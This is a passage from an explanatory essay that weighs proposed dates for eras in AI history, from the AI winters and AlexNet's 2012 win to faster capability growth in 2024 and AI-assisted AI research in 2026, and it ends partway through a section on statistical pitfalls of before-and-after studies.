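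The second argument is that researchers had been using graphics processors for training since 2005, including for convolutional networks by 2006 and support vector machines by 2008. These dates are right, but the early work had limited effect. According to Cireşan and colleagues, until 2007 programmers had to translate an algorithm into graphical operations, and the speed gains were modest. Then Nvidia released CUDA, a general-purpose programming language for its chips.

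In 2010, the Cireşan team's best digit-recognition network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card that did the main calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without the card, training would have taken about six months.

Sevilla and colleagues conclude that using graphics processors to train large models was "already common" by 2010, but their examples show only that it was possible. In March 2010, the Cireşan team asked why there was no literature on training very large, plain networks to read handwritten digits, one of the field's most popular tasks. Training on graphics processors also isn't a reliable sign of deep learning, since the 2011 winner of ImageNet's contest for locating objects used one to train a support vector machine.

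### Were the earlier results as strong?

Sevilla and colleagues also argue that AlexNet's large improvement wasn't unusual, because other neural networks had already broken records. The 2010 results support this only weakly. The Cireşan team reduced the error on handwritten digits from 0.39% to 0.35%, or from 39 mistakes to 35 on a test of 10,000 images, and a difference of four could easily be chance. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues then reached 0.31% by combining several networks.

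The language model made a clearer improvement. Mikolov's team used it to help a speech recogniser choose between possible transcriptions of newspaper text read aloud. On the final test, the share of wrong words fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, a relative reduction of 10%. The larger reduction of 18% in the paper's summary comes from the development data and a comparison where both models trained on the same amount of text. On recordings of meetings, a harder task, the reduction was about 5%.

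By early 2012, the results were much stronger. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, averaged the answers of several deep convolutional networks. They published these results in February, seven months before AlexNet:

- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, error fell from 18.5% to 11.2%, a relative reduction of 39%.
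- On handwritten Chinese characters, it fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, a reduction of 35%.
- On traffic signs, the networks made mistakes on 0.54% of the images, half the human error rate.

The first two reductions are about as large as AlexNet's margin over its nearest rival. The Chinese test was also close to ImageNet in scale, with 939,000 training images and 3,755 categories, although recognising a small grey character is easier than recognising an object in a photograph. These results are good evidence that deep learning succeeded in vision before AlexNet, and they support a date of 2011 or early 2012 better than 2010.

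| Model | Date | Weights | Depth | Graphics processors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | 2009 | 100 million | four layers | yes | training time cut from weeks to about a day |
| Cireşan and colleagues, digits | March 2010 | 12 million | five hidden layers | yes | error cut from 0.39% to 0.35% |
| Mikolov and colleagues | September 2010 | tens of millions possible | one hidden layer | none reported | word errors cut from 17.2% to 15.5% |
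| Cireşan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | February 2012 | about 13 million in eight networks | six hidden layers with weights | yes | error cut from 18.5% to 11.2% |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 60 million | seven hidden layers | yes | 16.4% error, against the runner-up's 26.2% |

The figure of 13 million for CIFAR-10 is calculated from the layer sizes in the paper. Each feature of AlexNet appears in at least one earlier row, but none of those models combined AlexNet's size and depth with such a large lead over competitors.

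### Speech recognition before AlexNet

Sevilla and colleagues' evidence from speech recognition is more persuasive because it concerns what researchers at several laboratories believed before the 2012 contest. In 2009, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton organised a workshop on deep learning for speech and argued that the subfield would need deep networks. By 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM agreed that these networks could bring major advances.

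*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presents the four groups' shared view. Most speech recognisers at the time combined a hidden Markov model, which modelled the sequence of sounds, with a Gaussian mixture model, which scored how well each possible sound matched a short stretch of the recording. The groups replaced the mixture model with a deep network. Three of them tested this on five large-vocabulary tasks, and it worked well on all five compared with highly tuned older systems.

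But the article, published in November 2012 after AlexNet's win, opens by stating that most current systems still used the older combination. Its authors came from groups that had succeeded with deep networks, so their agreement doesn't show that the rest of the field agreed. Their own systems still used the hidden Markov model, and they relied on a conventional recogniser to produce the labels for training the new network. The evidence suggests that leading laboratories changed their minds between 2009 and 2012, before deep networks were generally adopted.

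The four arguments are therefore about when modern deep learning first succeeded, which is a reasonable way to define the start of an era. But if first appearance is the only criterion, the start date can keep moving back. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey, dates the first proposals for deep networks to the 1960s.

The compute data can't settle the choice either. Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the doubling time after it (5.6 or 5.7 months) and shortens the one before it only from 21.3 to 19.6 months, partly because only seven of the 117 models in the fits fall between the two dates. Sevilla and colleagues say in their online summary that the era began between 2010 and 2012.

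### The cases for 2006 and 2009

Supporters of 2006 point to deep belief networks, which offered a way to train many layers at a time when this seldom worked. In a deep network that starts from random weights, error signals can become far too small or too large on their way back from the output, so some layers learn very slowly. Hinton's method first trained each layer separately, without labels. As Hinton and colleagues explain it, the rule for changing a weight was

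Δ*w*<sub>ij</sub> = ε × (⟨*v*<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>j</sub>⟩<sub>data</sub> − ⟨*v*<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>j</sub>⟩<sub>reconstruction</sub>)

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is an input unit and *h*<sub>j</sub> a hidden unit, each either on (1) or off (0), and ε sets the size of the step. The first average is how often both units are on when the layer receives real data, and the second is how often both are on when it receives its own reconstruction of that data. The weight rises if both units are on more often with real data than with reconstructions, which makes later reconstructions more realistic.

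The hidden units' values then become the data for training the next layer. Once every layer has been through this "pretraining", ordinary training with labels adjusts the whole network.

In 2009, Raina and colleagues wrote of a "flurry" of applications of the method, but they found existing algorithms too slow for large problems. Their version for graphics processors was up to 70 times faster.

The main objection to 2006 is that image recognition soon stopped needing this kind of pretraining. Cireşan's 2010 digit network didn't use it and slightly outperformed a network that did. In 2012, Cireşan and colleagues argued that fast hardware and enough labelled data made it unnecessary, though they said it might help with small datasets. AlexNet didn't use it either. The case for 2006 is stronger in speech recognition, where the four groups' systems still relied on pretraining in 2012.

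One argument for 2009 is that ImageNet was published that year. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and could have memorised a small dataset, so it would have been much less useful without more than a million labelled images from ImageNet. Raina's work on graphics processors and the speech workshop also date from 2009.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* objects that a big dataset doesn't drive progress on its own, and that a shared competition does. But even a competition seems not to have been enough, since nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011. The Cireşan team had also partly made up for a lack of data by slightly distorting the 60,000 training digits before each pass, so their networks rarely processed the same image twice. ImageNet was probably necessary for AlexNet's success, but its publication alone didn't change what most researchers did.

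### When other subfields adopted deep learning

Counts of contest entries are a good way to date the adoption of deep learning in image classification, but most other subfields have no similar count. Where it is unknown when deep learning became the majority approach, the table gives the nearest evidence.

| Subfield | First strong result | Majority adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2011–12, Cireşan's networks and AlexNet | 2013, among ImageNet entries |
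| Object detection | 2012, a contest on finding dividing cells in tissue images | by 2014, among ImageNet teams |
| Speech recognition | by 2011, Microsoft's system | after November 2012 |
| Language modelling | 2010, Mikolov's network | unknown; probably after April 2012 |
| Translation | September 2014, RNNsearch and Seq2Seq | unknown; Google introduced its large GNMT system in September 2016 |
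| Games | December 2013, DeepMind's DQN | unknown; leading poker programs still used other methods in 2019 |

Even within computer vision, researchers adopted deep learning at different times for different tasks. In 2013, the winner of ImageNet's detection task still relied on hand-designed descriptions of colour and texture, and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results. The next year, nearly all teams in the contest used convolutional networks, and the best detection score almost doubled.

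Language modelling had an early success but was slow to change. The usual method, n-grams, counted how often short sequences of words appeared. Mikolov's 2012 talk at Google, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, still ended with the question "Finally Beyond N-grams?" 18 months after the paper that Sevilla and colleagues cite as evidence for a 2010 start.

Translation may have taken longer partly because it needed more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Seq2Seq, a Google translation system, used about 120 times as much compute as AlexNet. Compute doesn't explain the delay in games. DQN, which learned to play video games from screen images, used less than a hundredth of AlexNet's compute but came out over a year later. Researchers probably had to find a way to combine deep networks with reinforcement learning before more compute could help.

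The poker programs Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019) used game theory and search instead of deep networks, so "majority adoption" may not be a useful idea for games. Koch and Peterson's field-wide date of 2013, which they found in conference papers, averages over these differences.

### Who was first?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory produced the Cireşan papers, disputes the view that AlexNet was the breakthrough. In his own history, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he credits his team with introducing convolutional networks of the winning type on graphics processors in 2011, and with the first superhuman result in a controlled visual recognition contest, on traffic signs. He counts eight international contests that the team won from 2009 to 2012 and describes the winning ImageNet network as a variant of the team's design.

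The February 2012 results support much of this claim. Schmidhuber's team had used deep convolutional networks and graphics processors to make large improvements before AlexNet entered the contest. But the word "variant" could also apply to the team's own networks. Cireşan and colleagues credit others with introducing and improving convolutional networks, and the 2010 digit paper mentions earlier versions that ran on graphics processors. AlexNet also added dropout and succeeded on a broader set of images.

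LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's account can serve as a reply, though they didn't write it as one. They recall, in a passage quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, that convolutional networks were "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until the 2012 contest. Deep learning's absence from the first two ImageNet contests supports their account. The traffic-sign contest is a partial exception, since Schmidhuber's history mentions a rival neural network that did better than any non-neural method.

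All of these researchers had a personal stake in the answer. Hinton helped to create AlexNet, LeCun had developed convolutional networks since the 1980s, and Schmidhuber was defending the laboratory's claim to have been first. They agree that the basic training method was old. In their 2010 paper, Cireşan's team called backpropagation, the standard way of passing errors back through a network, an "ancient algorithm". A later version of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, begins with an account of how backpropagation had disappointed its advocates in the 1980s.

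The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Schmidhuber's is about who first built successful networks, while LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's is about when most researchers took notice. The contest records support both, at least in computer vision.

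## What other divisions of the field's history have been proposed?

Historians and researchers have also divided the field's history by funding, leading ideas, hardware, kinds of model and model performance. The two best-supported boundaries are the loss of money and prestige in the late 1980s and a speed-up in measured capability during 2024. Several of the other proposals come from people who build AI systems, and describe a future they are working towards more than a change that has already happened.

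### Funding and reputation

In popular accounts, AI went through two "winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, when sponsors lost faith and cut funding. Accounts of the first winter usually start with a 1973 report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify ending its funding of a laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. According to these accounts, British funding then collapsed and American sponsors began to ask harder questions.

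In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field grew steadily throughout the supposed winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, a society for computing professionals. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it, while the ACM as a whole grew less than 5% a year. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s, after its rise had stalled in the mid-1960s, which popular accounts treat as a golden age.

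But membership measures how many people are interested in a field, and it can rise while funding and prestige fall. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières report in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018) that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI grants from the Air Force and ARPA, the agency later called DARPA, between 1964 and 1974. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. Such a change could badly hurt three laboratories without affecting most of SIGART's members. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories would have felt any slowdown most, and suggests that their researchers' memoirs and speeches then shaped how the whole field remembered the decade.

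Changes in AI's prestige are harder to date. AI researchers were four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but none won between 1975 and 1994. That gap can't show when the field's reputation fell, because it covers the AI boom of the 1980s as well as the supposed first winter, and awards come years after the work they honour. Haigh's figures are good evidence that the AI community didn't shrink in the 1970s, but they don't measure how much money its best-known laboratories lost. Establishing that would take a yearly record of funding.

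Haigh does accept the second winter. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s. The computer maker DEC said that two of these systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, and the market collapsed. DARPA started a large AI programme in 1983 and abandoned its main project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987.

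The start of this winter is fairly clear, but its end depends on the measure. Popular accounts end it in 1993. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump, because the phrase "artificial intelligence" kept getting rarer until 2010, when it was less than a third as common as at its peak. Also, no AI researcher won a Turing Award from 1995 to 2010.

Some of the fall in word counts probably came from researchers relabelling their work. In 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which funding disappeared and everyone renamed their projects. Researchers working on neural networks used other labels, such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". The slump wasn't worldwide, since South Korea's AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1991, the ACM's model curriculum made AI one of ten subjects for every computer science student.

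Research also changed in ways that a history of funding would miss, so a winter can be a real period in AI funding but a poor guide to the history of AI's ideas. DARPA held its first speech recognition contest in 1987, the same year it gave up on the vehicle. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI became more varied during the winter because people had lost faith in the dominant methods.

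### Ideas and communities

Divisions based on ideas often borrow from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of exemplary solutions and standards. When too many problems remain unsolved within it, they may adopt a new paradigm and begin to judge work differently. On this view, a period ends when most researchers change their minds about what counts as a good answer.

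Cardon and colleagues tell the history of AI as a contest between two such communities. Symbolic researchers wrote programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, while connectionists built neural networks that learn from examples. In their analysis, the two differ in where a machine gets its picture of the world and its goal. Symbolic researchers wrote both into the program, often by inventing a simplified world of blocks or board games, whereas connectionists put very little into the program and drew both from the data.

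To test whether the two communities existed, they collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" from Web of Science, a database of scientific literature. They took the 100 most-cited authors and linked those who were regularly cited together. A clustering algorithm then split the network in two, with John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who founded symbolic AI, in one group and Hinton and LeCun in the other. Such algorithms tend to find clusters in most networks, but this split matches what historians already knew about the people involved. The network combines all years, so it provides no dates for dividing the field's history into periods.

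To date the periods, the researchers compared two larger collections. One had 65,522 publications containing symbolic terms such as "expert system", and the other had 106,278 containing connectionist terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They counted the works that each collection cited, adjusting for the growth of the database. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and connectionism led from the mid-1990s.

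That is almost twenty years before 2013, when deep learning pulled ahead in the conference papers Koch and Peterson studied. The two results are compatible because Cardon compares only connectionism and symbolic AI. Neither list of search terms includes support vector machines or Bayesian networks, neural networks' main rivals in the 2000s, so connectionism could overtake symbolic AI while most machine learning researchers were using other methods.

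The count may also overstate connectionism's past strength. The chart starts in 1935, before either field existed, which suggests that it dates each citation by the year the cited work was published. If so, citations in thousands of deep learning papers from the 2010s added to the apparent influence of neural network research from the 1980s and 1990s. Some work also belongs to both sides. The title of DeepMind's 2016 article on AlphaGo contains both "deep neural networks" and "tree search", which are search terms for different collections.

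The study's interviews are better evidence that researchers' standards changed. A computer vision researcher described the meeting in October 2012 where the Toronto team presented AlexNet. The leading vision researchers believed that they had to understand and explain each part of a system, but a network that nobody could explain had beaten them by ten points. LeCun was asked how AlexNet differed from the networks of the 1980s and answered that they were "exactly the same". The interviewee was speaking more than five years later and got some details wrong, such as AlexNet's size. But if LeCun was right, the change that year was in what the audience would accept as a good result, as one would expect from Kuhn's account.

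The change was less complete than a Kuhnian revolution. In Koch and Peterson's data, deep learning outgrew rival approaches, but some supporters of those approaches did not switch to it.

### How many processors researchers could use together

OpenAI's 2018 post on training compute divides the field's history into four stages by hardware. Before 2012, researchers seldom used graphics processors for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, few researchers had the software and equipment to train on many at once, so most results came from using one to eight. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and specialised chips allowed some projects to use many more.

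The limit in the third stage came from data parallelism, in which each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. The chips then combine their results into one adjustment of the weights. Doubling the number of chips doubles the examples used for each adjustment, but after a point the extra examples barely improve it. OpenAI explained that larger training runs therefore had limited value until researchers found other ways to divide the work.

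OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The second stage covers 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days and the third covers 0.1 to 10, so the border between them is about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the third stage's upper limit is about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's later estimates fit these ranges well. SPPNet, the record-holder in June 2014, is below the border. The four record-holders from September 2014 to October 2015 are in the third range, and GNMT, from September 2016, is above it.

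The 2012 boundary is weaker because some teams were already training large networks on graphics processors by 2010, and OpenAI did not say how many others were. OpenAI also identified the stages by looking at a graph of about 15 systems.

OpenAI's stages describe only the largest projects, which weren't always the most influential. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors. So the design behind most current language models needed no more hardware than large projects had been using since 2014. OpenAI's division is sound as a history of what the biggest projects could do, and it doesn't recommend any direction for research.

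### Kinds of model and sources of learning

In 2021, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They describe a history in which applications have been built in increasingly uniform ways. With machine learning, many applications came to use the same few learning methods, and with deep learning, the same few network designs. Now many applications share a single model, such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They place the start of this new era around 2019, when adapting such a model became normal in language research.

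This proposal describes a real change in practice, and researchers could check its date by counting the papers each year that start from an existing model. But computer vision researchers had already been adapting networks trained on ImageNet for years, so the boundary fits language research better than the whole field. The proposal came from a new Stanford centre for the study of foundation models and was partly a plan for what researchers should study next.

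In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton divide recent history by what systems learn from. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they put AlphaGo in an "era of simulation" and start an "era of human data" with GPT-3, which learned from human-written text. In the coming "era of experience", systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

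The division works best as a history of a few famous systems, because the first two eras are hard to separate. Four years before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, AlexNet learned from more than a million images labelled by people, so computer vision already relied on human data before the era of simulation. The first versions of AlphaGo also began by imitating human players' moves.

The third era is a forecast. Silver and Sutton write that "we stand on the threshold" of it. Both have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, the method they expect to dominate. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at a reported one billion dollars. In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver argued that giving a system human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question,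 how it can learn to solve problems for itself. That argument supports pursuing the research whether or not a new era has begun.

Sutskever's division also leads to a claim about what researchers should do now. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and suggested adding "error bars to those years". In the first age, he said, people tried many ideas. After GPT-3, companies became convinced that they could get better results by putting more data and compute into the same recipe, a safer investment than research. Sutskever argued that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", because data is limited and another hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't transform everything.

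The compute data don't support Sutskever's names for the ages. The record for training compute grew faster from 2012 to 2016, during his "age of research", than compute for frontier language models has grown since 2020. Patel raised a similar point in the interview. Sutskever could reply that the ages describe how researchers chose their projects, and that in the first age they used more compute without treating it as the goal. Research topics did become more concentrated, which fits that reply, but Lu and colleagues found that this began in 2017, three years before his second age began.

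Sutskever also has a stake in the conclusion. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, while Patel pointed out that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. The smaller company is at a serious disadvantage if scale still decides who builds the best models, but it has a chance if new ideas matter more.

Later events don't clearly support a return to research. Sutskever soon added that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Coding agents then improved sharply at the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) attributes this to more scaling and more reinforcement learning, and finds almost no progress on problems that critics had called essential, such as learning continuously after training. Sutskever may still be right about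 what is missing, but his claim is about future systems and doesn't make 2025 the end of a period.

### Measured capability

Researchers can also divide the field's history by when models started to improve faster, rather than by what goes into them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best models' scores on the index have risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

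These rates come from separate lines for two kinds of model, and the periods overlap, so they don't measure the speed of progress before and after September 2024. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and five of its ten models came out after the first reasoning models. The reasoning line uses 13 models released between September 2024 and June 2026. Each line includes only models that set a record for their own kind.

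On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was also 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Any history of the period therefore has to account for a jump as well as a change in the rate of progress.

Non-reasoning models also seem to be improving faster than before. The best score among them rose 3.8 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 7.6 points in the following eight months.

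| Series | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, fitted line | March 2023–February 2025 | 6 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023–June 2024 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 | June 2024–February 2025 | 11 |
| Reasoning models, fitted line | September 2024–June 2026 | 14 |
| Best model of any kind, before a fitted break | December 2021–April 2024 | 8.3 |
| Best model of any kind, after a fitted break | April 2024–December 2025 | 15.5 |

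The rates in the second and third rows each depend on two models, and GPT-4's score has a 90% range of more than nine points, so the contrast could be partly due to chance. If it is real, something besides step-by-step reasoning was already improving models in 2024.

The last two rows come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which estimated the date of the break from the data. It tracked the best score by any model and put the break on 8 April 2024, with a 90% range from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That whole range falls before the first reasoning models. But the method required the trend lines before and after the break to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in September, the fitted line could reach the new level only by turning upwards earlier, so the April date may be too early.

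The statistical evidence for that break is moderate and is based on 17 record-setting models. The line with a break had a BIC only 3.4 lower than a straight line's, which is weak evidence by Lohn's rule of thumb. Adding the break raised twice the log-likelihood by about 9, less than Hansen's 1% threshold of 12.16 for a break at an unknown date.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI ran a broader test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and measured how well they predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. The curves included a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several that steepen continuously.

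The test covered four measures: the capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML, where a straight line fitted best. The pair of separate lines best described the other three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

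This is fairly strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause. Around the same time, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and let models spend more compute on answering. Several continuously steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* warns that real accelerations may have no single starting point. The three measures that sped up also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

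The size of the speed-up depends on the scale as well. Epoch AI's mathematics index, for example, assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, raising a model's ability from *b* to *b* + 1 lifts its chance of success from 50% to 73%, and another unit lifts it to 88%. Equal steps in ability are equal only because the formula defines them that way. If researchers stretched the top of the scale, the rate for recent models would rise although no answer had changed. The forum post *General capability* makes this objection to the capabilities index and compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

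Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, which avoids part of this problem. According to Wiblin, they doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months since. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. Both results support a change of pace in 2024. Training compute showed no matching acceleration, so periods based on compute would not include this boundary.

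### AI that does AI research

In 2026 some people proposed a newer boundary, the point at which AI systems begin to speed up their own development. Wiblin's July review examines the evidence Anthropic published in a post called "When AI builds itself". Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their systems, and each employee was delivering eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. When researchers had chosen a wrong direction, Anthropic's Mythos model suggested a better one 64% of the time, compared with only 20% when the researchers thought they had chosen well.

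Eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding becomes eight times as fast, a project takes 1/2 + 1/16 as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, and the amount of code would at most double too. The eightfold rise must therefore mean that researchers now use more code for each project, and the benefit depends on how useful the extra code is. Thomas Kwa of METR used a model of this kind to argue about the size of the effect, but noted that colleagues there disagreed with his conclusion.

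Surveys of staff are also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic in May and found that its survey of employees provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, and METR had found in earlier research that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Progress itself is a better measure. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in three months, but its successor two months later was back on the old trend. Wiblin attributes this to Mythos's unusually large size. In November, METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic, which estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled, according to a summary by Globaia. That is stronger evidence than a survey, although METR acknowledged that the public has to rely heavily on its judgement.

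This evidence covers only one company so far. A doubling there could come from more chips and staff as well as from AI doing research. There is also no agreed starting date, and any date in 2026 would be so close to the end of the record that statistical tests could hardly confirm it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are useful for research, while people who want governments to slow AI development have a reason to stress the same evidence. A few more years of data from several companies could show whether a new period should start in 2026.

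### What makes a boundary well justified?

A good boundary should meet five conditions:

- **Definition:** The proposal specifies what changed, so that evidence could count against it.
- **Comparison:** The same kind of measurement exists on both sides of the date.
- **Dating:** The date comes from a documented event or a statistical search, with a margin of error.
- **Second measure:** A different sample or measure shows the change at about the same time.
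- **Hindsight:** The change has already happened, and the case for it doesn't depend on a forecast or a research programme.

In the table, "partly" under "Second measure" means that other evidence is mixed or covers only part of the claim. The last row scores the change in the growth of training compute for comparison. None of the proposals fully meets every condition, but an idea with a low score isn't necessarily wrong. Silver and Sutton, for example, could be right about where AI is going, and historians could then date the change with evidence that doesn't exist yet.

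| Proposed boundary | Definition | Comparison | Dating | Second measure | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI winter, 1974 | partly | no | partly | no | yes |
| Second AI winter, late 1980s | yes | yes | start only | partly | yes |
| Symbolic to connectionist research, mid-1990s | yes | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Hardware stages, 2012, 2014 and 2016 | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
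| Foundation models, about 2019 | yes | no | no | no | partly |
| Era of experience, from 2025 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ages of research and scaling, 2020 and 2025 | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Faster capability growth, 2024 | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| AI doing AI research, 2026 | partly | partly | no | no | partly |
| Faster growth in training compute, about 2010 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |

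## What goes wrong when a study divides the record at one year?

Dividing a record at a single year can make steady growth look like a sudden break, and it can make one event seem responsible for changes that came years later. The choice of year has little effect on a long-run growth rate, but it can determine the result of a before-and-after study or a forecast.

### Steady growth

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in 2005 and 25% more every year after that. Its growth rate never changes, but a researcher who compares the five years from 2012 with the five years before will still find that the average number of papers per year tripled. Any other dividing year gives the same ratio.

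| Dividing year | Average, five years before | Average, five years from that year | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 164 | 501 | 337 | 3.05 |
| 2012 | 256 | 783 | 526 | 3.05 |
| 2014 | 401 | 1,223 | 822 | 3.05 |

The ratio between the two groups is always 1.25<sup>5</sup>, because each year in the later group comes five years after a matching year in the earlier one. The difference between them grows as the dividing year moves later, so a researcher could find a bigger apparent effect just by choosing a later dividing year.

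A significance test doesn't solve the problem. In a standard t-test on the logarithms, the two averages differ by five years' growth, and the standard error of that difference is one year's growth. The test statistic is therefore exactly 5, with a p-value of about 0.001, for any dividing year and any steady growth rate. The difference between the averages is real, but it isn't evidence of a break.

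Extending a straight line past the dividing year has a similar fault. A line fitted to the counts for 2007–2011 predicts 425 papers in 2012 and 649 in 2016, but the counts in those years are 477 and 1,164. The gap grows from 52 papers to 515, which looks like an effect that began in 2012 and then built up. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the counts and testing for a change in slope avoids this error. In this example, the change is zero.

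### Gradual adoption

Some changes are real but slow. Suppose the share of papers that use a new method follows this invented S-curve, where *t* is the year:

share = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.8(*t* − 2014)</sup>)

The share is 4% in 2010, 17% in 2012, 50% in 2014, 83% in 2016 and 96% in 2018. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 × ln 9 / 0.8, or about 5.5 years.

A study that divides this record at 2012 puts most of the transition in its later group. With five years on each side, the average share is 3% before and 50% after. The difference of 47 percentage points is less than half the full change, because the later group mixes years when few researchers used the method with years when most did. Dividing at 2014 instead gives a difference of 66 points.

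A field can change gradually overall even if each part of it switches suddenly. If five subfields of equal size switch one after another from 2012 to 2016, the share of the field that has switched rises by 20 percentage points a year, and any single dividing year is correct for at most one subfield. This problem is realistic because deep learning reached image classification, translation and games at different times.

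### Did the ImageNet contest bring companies into AI research?

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treat 2012 as the date of a natural experiment. They argue that few researchers expected graphics processors to make deep learning so successful, and that AlexNet's win suddenly favoured organisations with a lot of computing power. Because those organisations hadn't planned for it, comparing AI conferences with other computer science conferences should show how deep learning changed who publishes.

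Their data cover 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences focus on AI, including NeurIPS, ICML and the main vision and language meetings. The other 47 cover subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing. For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as the 46 technology companies on *Fortune*'s 2018 list of the world's 500 largest.

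Nobody can observe what would have happened at AI conferences without deep learning, so the researchers estimated it with a synthetic control. In its basic form, this is a weighted average of unaffected cases that matches the affected case before the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the count of company papers at an AI conference matched the average count at two other conferences until 2011. If those two have 20 and 30 in 2015, the prediction for the AI conference is 25. If it has 60, the estimated effect of deep learning is 35 papers.

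Ahmed and Wahed used a more general version:

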